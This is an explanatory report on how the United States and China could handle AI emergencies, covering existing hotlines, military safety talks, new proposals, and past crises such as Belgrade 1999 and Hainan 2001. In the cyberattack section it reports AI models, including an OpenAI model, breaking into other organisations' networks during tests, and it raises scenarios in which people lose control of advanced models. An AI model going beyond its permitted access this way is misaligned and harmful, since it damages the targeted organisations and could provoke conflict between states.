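# Crisis Management Bodies for AI Emergencies Between the United States and China

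## What is an AI emergency between the United States and China, and who would handle it?

An AI emergency between the United States and China is an event in which an AI system's action or output could push the two states into a confrontation unless people deal with it within minutes to days. In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed, self-steering US Navy boat patrols an assigned area of the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of its neighbours. A software fault sends the boat out of its area and towards a Chinese coast guard ship ten nautical miles away, which it will reach in twenty minutes at 30 knots. The American operators can see that the boat has strayed, but it no longer responds to their commands. The Chinese crew see a fast boat with nobody on board coming straight at them, and their ship's target-recognition software marks it as a probable attack.

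The boat's departure is an AI incident, which is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or a dangerous misunderstanding. It is also an AI emergency, which is an AI incident that could lead to a confrontation between states unless somebody handles it within minutes to days. If the boat had rammed another American vessel in home waters, that would have been an incident but not an emergency. The mark on the Chinese screen is AI-generated information, which is anything an AI system produces that reaches decision-makers, such as a warning, a target identification, a summary, a forecast, a recommendation or a synthetic image.

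*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh, 2026), written for the think tank IAPS, counts only discrete events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. The definition used here does not treat these as emergencies either, but it does include dangerous misunderstandings, even if no machine has damaged anything. A false intelligence report, for example, hurts nobody until someone acts on it, and waiting until then to treat it as an incident may be too late.

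Vocabulary is also a practical problem between the two countries. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have brought American and Chinese experts together for unofficial talks on AI and national security. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams found that they needed a glossary from each side to be sure what the other meant. Unlike these experts, who had years, a duty officer reading an urgent message about an "autonomous" boat would have only minutes to work out what the sender meant.

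### Channel, team and committee

News reports about US-China crisis arrangements often use the word "hotline" without distinguishing three things: a crisis channel, a crisis management team, and a decision committee. A crisis channel is an agreed line or procedure that two governments use to send each other urgent messages. It has no role in making decisions. A crisis management team is the working-level group that gathers and checks information and drafts options. A decision committee is the senior group that chooses among those options or advises the leader who does. Here, "crisis body" means a team or a committee, national or joint, but not a channel.

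In the case of the drone boat, an American officer would use the channel to tell Beijing that the boat has malfunctioned and that nobody ordered it to approach. Before anyone can send that message, the team has to find out whether it is true. Its members call the boat's operators and manufacturer, read the last data the boat transmitted, and ask whether an intruder could have taken control of it. They also list what the United States could do: keep trying the shutdown command, ask the Chinese ship to move out of the way, or sink the boat. If there is time for it to meet, a decision committee decides whether to fire a weapon close to a Chinese ship. Beijing also needs a team to judge whether the American message is believable and a committee to decide how to respond.

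So even a line that works perfectly can be of little use. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders who endorse AI cooperation get "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds, coordinate economic and security interests, and authorise the next step. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Baptista and Chen (2026) in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, says Chinese officials do not want to talk to Washington until their top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. If she is right, the answer to the message about the boat might not come until long after the collision, even if the message arrived within a minute.

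### The four phases of a crisis

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, proposed a simple model of an "AI-powered military crisis" as an interaction between states that runs through initiation, action, effect and response. Sisson does not assign teams or committees to these phases. The assignments in the last column below are this report's own, based on the definitions above.

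| Phase | What happens | The drone boat | Who is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | A technical failure, or a government's use of an AI-enabled system, starts the crisis | A fault corrupts the boat's navigation | The operators, then the US crisis management team, looking for the cause |
| Action | The system does something that other states can observe | The boat closes on the Chinese ship | The US team, sending an explanation over the channel; the Chinese captain, acting on standing orders |
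| Effect | People, infrastructure, military forces or the environment suffer harm | A collision injures Chinese sailors | Both national teams, establishing what happened |
| Response | The harmed state limits the damage, engages the other military or retaliates | China seizes the boat, or sends warships | The decision committees in both capitals |

In the twenty minutes shown in the table, a senior group is unlikely to meet, read a paper and make a decision. The Chinese captain will decide whether to fire, under rules that his superiors wrote beforehand. A decision committee is therefore most useful before the crisis, when it can approve those rules, and after the first harm, when it can restrain the response.

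Sisson's account of the initiation phase explains why the other side finds the event so hard to interpret. She lists three types of technical failure: an error in the AI model that engineers can identify, an error they cannot identify (because the model is opaque or is itself malicious), and a signal that natural conditions distort by chance. She also lists four types of government use, in which a government disrupts or destroys the function of something, either intentionally, or by accident or without authorisation. Other states see only what the platform does, not which of these seven origins lies behind it. The crew of the coast guard ship would see a boat coming closer whether the cause was a navigation error, a hack or a deliberate attempt to ram them.

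The side that owns the system can usually rule out some of the seven, so its crisis management team has useful information to send. The other side may not believe it, because a government that had ordered a ramming would also call it a malfunction. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, proposes in his reply to Sisson that crisis channels should include technical means of telling a genuine failure from a hostile act, but he does not specify those means.

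The response can prolong the crisis. A state that sends its own AI-enabled systems to deal with the first one creates new chances for a failure or a provocation, which can restart the four phases. Sun adds that machine failure seldom causes a crisis by itself, and that misreadings and deliberate acts by several parties usually contribute. In the example, a fault puts the boat in the wrong place, and the situation becomes dangerous because of what the Chinese crew think it is doing there.

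The model covers only part of the subject because it begins with military platforms. Without involving any, a private person can forge a video, or a company's AI model can break into a foreign network during a test. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who also replied to Sisson, addresses both possibilities. He suggests protecting official US-China communications against synthetic media and wants the two countries to explore cooperation on scenarios in which people lose control of the most advanced models.

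### Four kinds of emergency

Emergencies can be sorted into four kinds by what has gone wrong: an autonomous system malfunctions, a decision-support or warning system gives a false or misleading output, people believe synthetic media is real, or an advanced model carries out a cyberattack or escapes human control. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, instead traces five pathways by which military AI could raise the risk of war. These include uncrewed systems and effects on decision-making, but also slow shifts in the military balance, which are too gradual for a crisis team to handle. The four kinds are more useful for asking who would notice an emergency first and how long they would have to respond. Sisson points out that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any of them, so they cannot be ranked by likelihood. The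 times given below are rough judgements.

#### Malfunction of an autonomous system

The drone boat is invented, but the fault is plausible. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled unexpectedly, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, Reuters reported the following month. The operators were watching their own boats in a planned exercise in home waters, yet they were still trying to diagnose the stalled boat when the other hit it, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

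The operators will normally notice first if they still receive data from the vehicle. If the link is down, the crew of the ship in the vehicle's path may be the first to know. Contact may be only minutes away, and the two governments may then argue over the cause for hours or days. Sun suggests contested maritime zones as a focus for joint exercises, and this kind of emergency suits rehearsal well because the setting is predictable and one side holds facts that the other urgently needs.

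#### False or misleading output

Here the error begins inside one government, and the other may not know that anything is wrong. The clearest public case dates from spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, revealed that a report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The analyst had misidentified the cargo, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The account rests on four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

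The reporting indicates that the US military came close to boarding a Chinese vessel because of a false document. That is serious, but it falls short of the near miss with nuclear war that Biddle describes. US analysts were best placed to catch the mistake, if they examined the evidence behind the summary and resisted automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. China might have learned of the document only when the boarding party arrived. A crisis channel cannot help a government that does not yet know it is wrong, so handling this kind of emergency depends most on the national team.

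An incident with a ship at sea may leave hours or days for checking, but a warning of incoming missiles leaves minutes. The two militaries may also worry about different mistakes. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors, unlike American military analysts, mostly wanted to avoid false negatives (real attacks that a system misses). The Jamestown paper also finds very little about false alarms in the 2020 edition of a leading Chinese text on military strategy. The analysis and the strategy text are both several years old, and published writings are an uncertain guide to what officers do on duty.

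#### Synthetic media taken as real

The public often sees a forged video before officials do. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms spread widely. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered a harder case for Washington, in which a fake video shows Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president during a crisis. Congressional leaders might immediately demand a tougher American response. Even if officials suspected the video was fake and disregarded it, an angry public could still press the White House to act, while doubt about what was real would probably slow its decisions.

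Politics therefore limits the time to respond as much as technology does, and there may be only a few hours before silence starts to look like weakness or confirmation. Someone other than the two governments may have made the video, so neither may have records that settle the question, and a Chinese denial would do little to persuade Washington then. A forgery could also enter the crisis channel as a cloned voice or a false text. To guard against this, Kahl proposes that the two sides agree on ways to verify voice and text messages, and that each promise not to use AI to imitate the other's communications.

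#### Cyberattack or loss of control

In this kind of emergency, a private company or the engineers defending the network the model has entered may be the first to notice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks during internal tests, as Biddle recounts. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during a training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and Beijing would have viewed the same intrusion into a Chinese ministry very differently. A text published by Tsinghua CISS warns that deep mistrust makes it easy to misread AI-enabled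 cyber incidents as intentional escalation.

AI emergencies differ widely in how quickly governments must respond. The response to an intrusion into a statistics service could wait for days. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the American or Chinese government might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to the American and Chinese experts whose proposals Baptista and Chen describe. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, worries about exchanges between machines in which one country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates before anyone has understood the first event. He wants a military hotline so that a government could at least say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

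A real emergency may be of more than one kind. The drone boat might have strayed because someone hacked it, and a forged video of the collision could appear online before the real footage. A crisis management team first has to establish which of these problems it has.

### What exists today

No joint US-China team or committee for AI emergencies is publicly known. If the drone boat strayed tomorrow, each government would rely on its own bodies. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the White House announced a group of AI developers and providers of essential services in July 2026. Its members are to share information about software weaknesses that advanced AI finds and to coordinate responses. China's 2025 national emergency response plan places AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to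 Karson and Koh. Neither of these domestic arrangements gives an official in one capital a counterpart in the other.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel between their governments. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff it. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that humans must take part in any major military action, but he did not mention a joint body (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

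Everything beyond that has only been proposed. Karson and Koh propose a voluntary notification channel, run by civilian agencies and limited to technical facts about incidents. Jiang proposes a military-run hotline. Neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals, which include Jiang's, when Baptista and Chen wrote about them in September. The two presidents met in Washington a week later.

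## Which channels already connect the two governments in a crisis?

American officials who wanted to warn Beijing about the drone boat would probably think first of two secure lines, one between the presidents and one between the defence ministries. The two militaries also hold safety meetings twice a year. In 2014 they agreed two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major activities and one on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Officials often call all of these "channels", but the safety meetings are too infrequent to carry urgent messages.

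Most of these arrangements followed a dispute between the two governments. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026) describe a recurring sequence: tension rises, China suspends military contacts, and the two sides then negotiate a new mechanism or restart an old one. They argue that Beijing values these negotiations as a way to repair relations but doubts that rapid communication helps much in most crises. Chinese leaders fear that a hotline emboldens the United States to operate close to China, much as a seatbelt might embolden a fast driver. A new agreement is therefore good evidence that relations have improved, but weaker evidence that anyone will answer a call in a crisis.

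### The presidential link

In April 1998, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Chinese Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced a secure telephone link between the two presidents. Negotiations over the link had begun after the 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. Albright said it would help the leaders "communicate rapidly, directly and candidly whenever the need should arise".

That wording covers any subject, so a president could use the link for a stray boat, a forged video or an intrusion by an AI model. One leader asks to speak to the other, who can decline or delay, as Jiang Zemin did for several days in 1999 after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Relations between the two leaders are much warmer now. Trump and Xi met in China in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. But there is no publicly known recent use of the link in an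 emergency, and frequent summits do not show how quickly either leader would take an unplanned call.

The link between the two presidents has more authority than any other channel because both can give orders to their armed forces. That is also a reason to use it late. A president needs a briefing first, and the crisis management team may still be trying to find out why the boat strayed. If Trump told Xi that a software fault was to blame and the team then found signs of a hack, correcting that statement would do more damage than correcting one made by a duty officer.

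### The Defense Telephone Link

The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) connects the two defence ministries. American defence officials proposed it in the early 2000s for crisis management and confidence building, but the two sides did not agree to it until February 2008. Since 2015 it has also carried video. The US defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officer, have tried to reach their Chinese counterparts on it.

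A DTL call requires the receiving side's consent. The sequence below, for the drone boat case, is a reconstruction and not an official procedure. It is based on what Freeman and McFarland report about past attempts and how the Chinese system works.

1. The US crisis management team drafts an explanation, and the Pentagon asks the Chinese defence ministry for a call.
2. The Chinese officials who receive the request refer it upwards. They have little authority to answer it themselves, and anyone below the top who dealt directly with a foreign government could face charges of foreign influence.
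3. The top leadership consults the relevant parts of the party and the state and settles on a response, which may take days or longer.
4. Beijing accepts the call, refuses it or leaves the request unanswered. When it refused a call in February 2023, after a US Air Force fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.
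5. If Beijing accepts, the two officials speak by telephone or video. The Chinese side can give the position that its leaders have already approved, but a new question would probably have to go back up to them.

Most of the delay comes between the request's arrival in Beijing and the reply, so faster equipment would hardly shorten it. Washington can also lose time while its team checks the facts, but Freeman and McFarland think more Americans below the top level may have the power to make decisions as events happen.

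In autumn 2020, when Beijing feared an imminent American attack, it took a call from General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Freeman and McFarland contrast this with the balloon incident and suggest that the two governments may disagree about what counts as a crisis. If they are right, Beijing is more likely to answer the DTL in an AI emergency that looks like the start of an attack than in one it regards as an embarrassment for the United States, such as an American company's model breaking into a Chinese network.

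Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, proposes adding a text-only line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A relatively junior Chinese official could then confirm receipt without committing the leadership to anything. In the case of the boat, the Americans would know that their explanation had arrived, but somebody in Beijing would still have to pass it to the captain of the coast guard ship before he opened fire.

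The two governments also set up a hotline on cybercrime and related issues in 2016. Its subject is closer to an AI-enabled cyberattack than that of any other older channel. Its current status is unclear, and an intrusion by a model that nobody told to break in is hard to classify as a crime.

### Safety talks and the 2014 memoranda

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) dates from January 1998, three months before the presidential link was announced. Under it, delegations from the two militaries meet on a set schedule to discuss safety at sea and in the air, so neither side has to request urgent contact. The South China Morning Post describes the purpose as defusing tensions and avoiding collisions. China suspended the meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

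Meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement have resumed. A working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, and a second working group met alongside the annual session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), the Shanghai delegations reviewed how the two sides had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and discussed topics for the 2027 working group. The notice does not mention AI or uncrewed vessels.

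The two MMCA meetings in 2026 were almost six months apart, so the MMCA can't help while an uncrewed vessel is drifting off course. It could help beforehand, because naval officers who already meet to discuss collisions are well placed to agree on what such a vessel should do when it loses contact with its operators, or on a signal that marks it as out of control. After a collision, the same officers could review the data together.

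Washington and Beijing already disagree about military encounters near China's coast. Washington wants rules that make them safer, while Beijing would prefer that they did not happen. China-US Focus, an online magazine, says that Washington gives priority to managing crises and Beijing to preventing them. *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies*, a 2026 editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, stressed that the Chinese military's statement on the Hawaii meeting also condemned close-in reconnaissance and "freedom of navigation" operations.

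The two memoranda of 2014 set out what the militaries should do between meetings. Washington and Beijing agreed on them in the same year that the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the military and China left a joint working group on cybersecurity. Neither is legally binding. Under the first, each side notifies the other of "major military activities". The second contains the rules of behaviour for air and maritime encounters that the delegations reviewed in Shanghai. In 2015 the two sides added annexes, including one on encounters between aircraft and one on crisis communication, and identified the DTL as a way to pass on information under the notification memorandum.

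On paper, the two governments' duty to inform each other is already linked to a line they can use to do so. But notification suits activities a government has planned, such as an exercise. A government cannot announce a navigation fault in advance, and a drone boat on a routine patrol may not count as a major activity.

The encounter rules come closer to covering the drone boat's case, but they work only if someone controlling each vessel can follow them, and the boat no longer responds to its operators. They are also an understanding between the two militaries, and the ship in the boat's path belongs to China's coast guard. An American officer could not safely assume that the ship's captain had trained on them.

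### The crisis communications working group

In 2020, after China expelled American journalists and Washington closed the Chinese consulate in Houston, the two militaries established a Crisis Communications Working Group. DW's *US, China seek guardrails as Taiwan tensions persist* (2024) reports that the idea returned four years later, when the Pentagon welcomed plans for a "crisis communication group" after the two defence chiefs met in Singapore.

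The group is now called the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. The addition of "Prevention" may be a concession to Beijing's priorities, although neither government has said so. The group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Pentagon calls the group annual, but if the count starts in 2020, it has met four times in about six years.

Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side at the crisis communications talks in November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the Americas and Oceania bureau in the international cooperation office of China's People's Liberation Army, led the Chinese side. They discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate more quickly.

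Of the existing bodies, this group looks most like a joint crisis body, but it is not one as this report uses the term. Its members design and repair the channels. They do not gather information during an emergency, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they go on duty when one begins. Both leaders specialize in relations between the two countries, so they would need engineers to judge whether a target-recognition system had made a mistake. Still, people in Carras's and Wang's posts know whom to call on the other side, and an AI crisis team would need people like that.

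### Talks between theatre commanders

Both militaries give regional commanders control over the forces in a large area, which the Chinese call a theatre. Direct talks between these commanders could help in an emergency at sea, because they can order their own ships to slow down or move away without waiting for ministers to talk.

China cancelled talks between the two countries' theatre commanders after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that the commanders should speak by telephone. The first conversation was a video call in September 2024 between Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander for the Indo-Pacific, and General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command, whose area includes the South China Sea.

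More recent contact has taken place at conferences. General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theatre Command faces Taiwan, led a delegation to a 2026 meeting of defence chiefs in Victoria, Canada, where it held separate talks with American representatives, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Asked in mid-November about reports that the US defence secretary and the Pacific commander might soon visit China, Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Chen Xi confirmed only that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

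These contacts all took weeks or months to arrange. There is no publicly known standing line between the regional headquarters with an officer on duty at each end. A Chinese commander might also hesitate to take an unexpected call for the same reasons that slow the DTL. Still, a commander who has already met his counterpart may find it easier to ask permission to talk to him.

The U.S.-China Military-to-Military Initiative, formerly the Sanya Dialogue, provides another, unofficial channel by bringing together retired four-star generals and admirals from both countries. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial talks like these for the successful call in 2020, because the talks conveyed Chinese concerns to the Pentagon. Retired officers can tell each other frankly what their governments fear, but they have no authority to command forces.

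### The military memorandum of 2026

The channels worked poorly for several years. By August 2021, diplomats and trade officials from the two countries were meeting again, but Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted that Beijing still seemed reluctant to reopen crisis communication. Military contacts broke down again over Taiwan and the balloon. According to The Diplomat (2024), they resumed in December 2023 with a video call between General Charles Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Liu Zhenli, head of the Joint Staff Department of China's Central Military Commission.

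The Trump administration then announced its own effort. After meeting Admiral Dong Jun, China's defence minister, in November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they had agreed to set up channels "to deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise". They would meet again to settle the details, according to The Watch, a US military magazine. By July 2026, a senior Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, was describing military communication as "stronger than it has been in years" and said the United States was repairing a "once broken" channel, as Robson (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes. Smith was speaking at a Chinese embassy celebration of the PLA's anniversary, where a positive assessment was to be expected. The 2026 calendar of meetings supports his assessment, but only for routine contact.

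In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The quoted phrase is from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which reports on the release that followed Xi's visit to Washington. The agreement on an AI incident channel, reached at the same summit, is a separate commitment. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the promise of a memorandum to the Chinese foreign ministry, whose one-page statement gave few details. It is not known who would use the new arrangements or whether either side would have to answer within a set time.

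The working group met five weeks later, and neither government announced a signing. On 15 November the Russian magazine Profil summarised a South China Morning Post report that cited unnamed sources. According to the summary, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), talks on the memorandum were moving slowly because of disagreements within the US administration, and the two sides were trying to reach an agreement before the Shenzhen summit.

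This is weak evidence because it comes second-hand from anonymous people whose side in the talks is unclear. But the claim of a divided administration is plausible. Before he left for China, Trump said that some of his team wanted friendly ties with Beijing and others wanted "a blowup", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit* (2026). He was talking about China policy in general, so the remark does not show that the same division held up the memorandum.

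No signing is publicly known as of late November 2026. At a three-way summit with the United States and Russia in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi was still calling for "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" to be set up, and the Global Times account of that week's military contacts does not mention a signed text. Two months is a short time compared with the years it took to negotiate the DTL.

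The memorandum's terms will matter more than its date. Another line between the same two ministries would not shorten the delay in Beijing. A promise to acknowledge every urgent message within, say, fifteen minutes would be modest, but it would improve on every channel in the table below. The table shows the condition of each channel in late November 2026 and what it lacks for an AI emergency. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above.

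| Channel | Who is at each end | How contact starts | Condition | What it lacks for an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential link (1998) | The two presidents | One leader asks to speak to the other | Leaders meet often; no recent emergency use publicly known | Speed, and technical staff on the call |
| MMCA (1998) | Delegations from the two militaries | Scheduled meetings | Active; met in May and November 2026 | Any role while an emergency is under way |
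| DTL (2008) | Defence ministers or top officers | One ministry requests a call, which the other may refuse | In place; Beijing refused a call in 2023 | A duty to reply, and technical staff |
| Notification memorandum (2014) | The two militaries | One side notifies the other, possibly over the DTL | Nonbinding; current use unclear | Clear coverage of accidents and faults |
| Encounter rules (2014) | Crews of ships and aircraft | Crews apply the rules when they meet | Nonbinding; under review each year | An answer to vessels that nobody controls, and clear coverage of coast guards |
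| Cybercrime hotline (2016) | Officials who deal with cybercrime | Unclear | Unclear | A clear remit for AI systems that act without instructions |
| Working group (2020) | Pentagon and PLA officials who handle relations between the two countries | Scheduled meetings | Active; fourth meeting in November 2026 | Staff on duty, technical experts and authority over forces |
| Theatre commander talks | Regional commanders | By arrangement, or at conferences | Occasional | A standing line and technical staff |
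| Military memorandum (2026) | The two militaries | Unknown | No signing publicly known | Published terms |

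## What happened when those channels were needed?

In the crises since 1999 that have a public timeline, Beijing's quickest reply to an urgent American approach took about twelve hours, while the drone boat would reach the Chinese ship in twenty minutes. After the 2023 balloon incident, the two countries' military leaders held no talks for more than ten months. Whether an AI incident channel could get a faster reply depends on why Beijing stayed silent, and the crises are the best evidence of the reason.

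### Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. President Bill Clinton thought it was an accident and seems at first to have expected others to think so too. When Tony Blair, the British prime minister, told him on 8 May that "these things happen", Clinton replied that he had said the same, according to the White House's *Telcon with British Prime Minister Blair* (1999). Chinese newspapers and officials insisted the attack was deliberate. Crowds in Beijing threw rocks at the American embassy and trapped the ambassador inside.

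Clinton asked that weekend to speak to Jiang Zemin, to explain the mistake and to get help in restraining the crowds. The Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999) reports that the new presidential link went unused and that Jiang instead talked to President Boris Yeltsin over the line between Beijing and Moscow on Monday 10 May. Clinton apologised in public. China suspended high-level military exchanges and, according to its Foreign Ministry, demanded severe punishment for those responsible. Clinton signed a condolence book for the victims on 13 May. Jiang took his call the following night, about six days after Clinton had asked to speak to him and only after the public apology. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000) says that Clinton expressed regret during the call and promised an investigation.

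Nine weeks later a call between the same two men went much better, and this time Clinton had something to say that Beijing wanted to hear. On 18 July Jiang agreed to talk at Clinton's request, and Clinton assured him that American policy on Taiwan had not changed, according to *The Solemn Position of the Chinese Government on the Taiwan Question*, a Foreign Ministry statement.

### Hainan, 2001

At 9:07 a.m. on Sunday 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided 104 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The time and distance come from *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* by Tang (2009), China's foreign minister at the time of the collision. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a military airfield on the island, where Chinese forces detained its crew of 24.

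The American ambassador, retired admiral Joseph Prueher, tried to reach the Chinese foreign ministry as soon as he heard. It was a Sunday morning and "there was no one home", an American diplomat recalled in ADST's oral history archive (2016). The ministry called back at about nine in the evening, Prueher told The Wire China (2026). By then it had chosen a negotiator and given him five points to make: the Americans had invaded Chinese airspace, rammed the fighter and landed without permission, and they owed an apology and reparations. President George W. Bush had less success, trying about twelve times to call Jiang over "several agonizing days", according to The Wire China's *What happens when communication channels between the presidents of the two most* (2021).

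Officials in Beijing probably spent much of that Sunday finding out what had happened. Admiral Dennis Blair, then head of US Pacific Command, learned at a seminar years later that the capital had received five reports from Hainan, from senders including the navy, the army commander, the senior party official and the governor. No two reports agreed. Chinese participants told him that officials had not known what to do. Ted Gong, an American consular officer on Hainan, recalled in the second part of the oral history, also from The Wire China (2026), that he could speak to senior people in Washington almost at once, while his Chinese counterparts told him they had no telephone line to Beijing.

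During the silence, the White House had to guess at Beijing's intentions. Dennis Wilder, who led the CIA's China analysts, said it asked the agency whether Beijing was testing a new president, and that by the fifth day people had the words "hostage situation" in the back of their minds. His team thought nobody in Beijing had planned the collision. Chinese censors were deleting calls to attack the American embassy, and on 4 April Jiang left for a tour of Latin America, which Wilder took as a sign that Jiang did not want a crisis.

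Tang describes the first day quite differently. At three in the afternoon, six hours after the collision, Pacific Command published a statement calling for the return of the aircraft and its crew. Tang complains that it contained "not a single word" about the missing pilot, and he took it as an attempt to manipulate public opinion. Prueher had been phoning the ministry for hours when the statement came out. Tang also considered a collision almost inevitable, because China had often protested about American surveillance flights and Washington had ignored the protests. But Blair had also warned China a few weeks before the collision, sending word through the defence attaché in Beijing that Chinese pilots were flying dangerously close. The attaché delivered the message, but Blair never found out whether it went any further.

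The two sides argued about blame for two days before Prueher, with Secretary of State Colin Powell's approval, dropped the question. They then worked through six drafts of a letter. The final text, *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (Prueher, 2001), says that the Americans are "very sorry" about the pilot and about the landing, and that "the full picture of what transpired is still unclear". Beijing called it an apology, but Washington did not. The crew left on 12 April, eleven days after the collision, though the two governments had never agreed on its cause.

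Divisions within the US government then delayed the aircraft's return. Prueher says the Chinese had privately told him it could fly home at the end of May, but the Pentagon took over the talks and sent a negotiator who tried to dictate terms. Tang also noticed the split between the State and Defense Departments.

Communication was also slow in later incidents at sea. In March 2009, a year after the agreement on the DTL, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, recalled in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). It took about 24 hours for military officials to talk. Freeman and McFarland recount that in 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, and then ignored them. Neither side seems to have used the DTL.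 The seizure is the closest precedent for the drone boat, and the only quick response was the Chinese ship's acknowledgment of the radio messages.

### The war scare of 2020 and 2021

In October 2020, although there had been no collision or explosion, Chinese officials were reading intelligence that made them mistakenly fear a surprise American strike, according to three sources quoted in Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*. Press reports added to the tension, including one about a possible drone attack, which Washington denied, according to Reuters' *Chinese, U.S. military chiefs hold crisis communication, says China defence ministry* (2020).

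Milley later gave the US Senate an account of his calls and their dates, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. On 22 October Defense Secretary Mark Esper told him to contact his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. His staff sent the request on 26 October through the American defence attaché's office in Beijing, and the two generals spoke by video on 30 October. Milley wrote that such calls take "days if not weeks" to arrange, so four days was fairly quick. Lower-ranking officials had prepared for the generals' call with a video call on 20 October and a working group meeting on 28 and 29 October.

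The call did not end the scare. On 3 November Milley's staff asked for another call on 18 November, but his timeline does not list one. President Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November, and an American admiral then made an unannounced visit to Taiwan. A Chinese military source quoted in South China Morning Post's *China feared US was trying to provoke a reaction* said the visit made Beijing suspect a plot to provoke a war. Milley's assurance must have looked doubtful to Beijing within weeks. The PLA raised its concerns with American attachés and sent a messenger to the US consulate in Hong Kong.

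On 31 December the PLA asked for a call, offering 8 or 15 January. Two days before a crowd stormed the US Capitol, the two sides settled on 8 January, so the riot did not prompt the call, although it gave Milley more to explain. By 30 January American reports indicated that Chinese forces were lowering their readiness.

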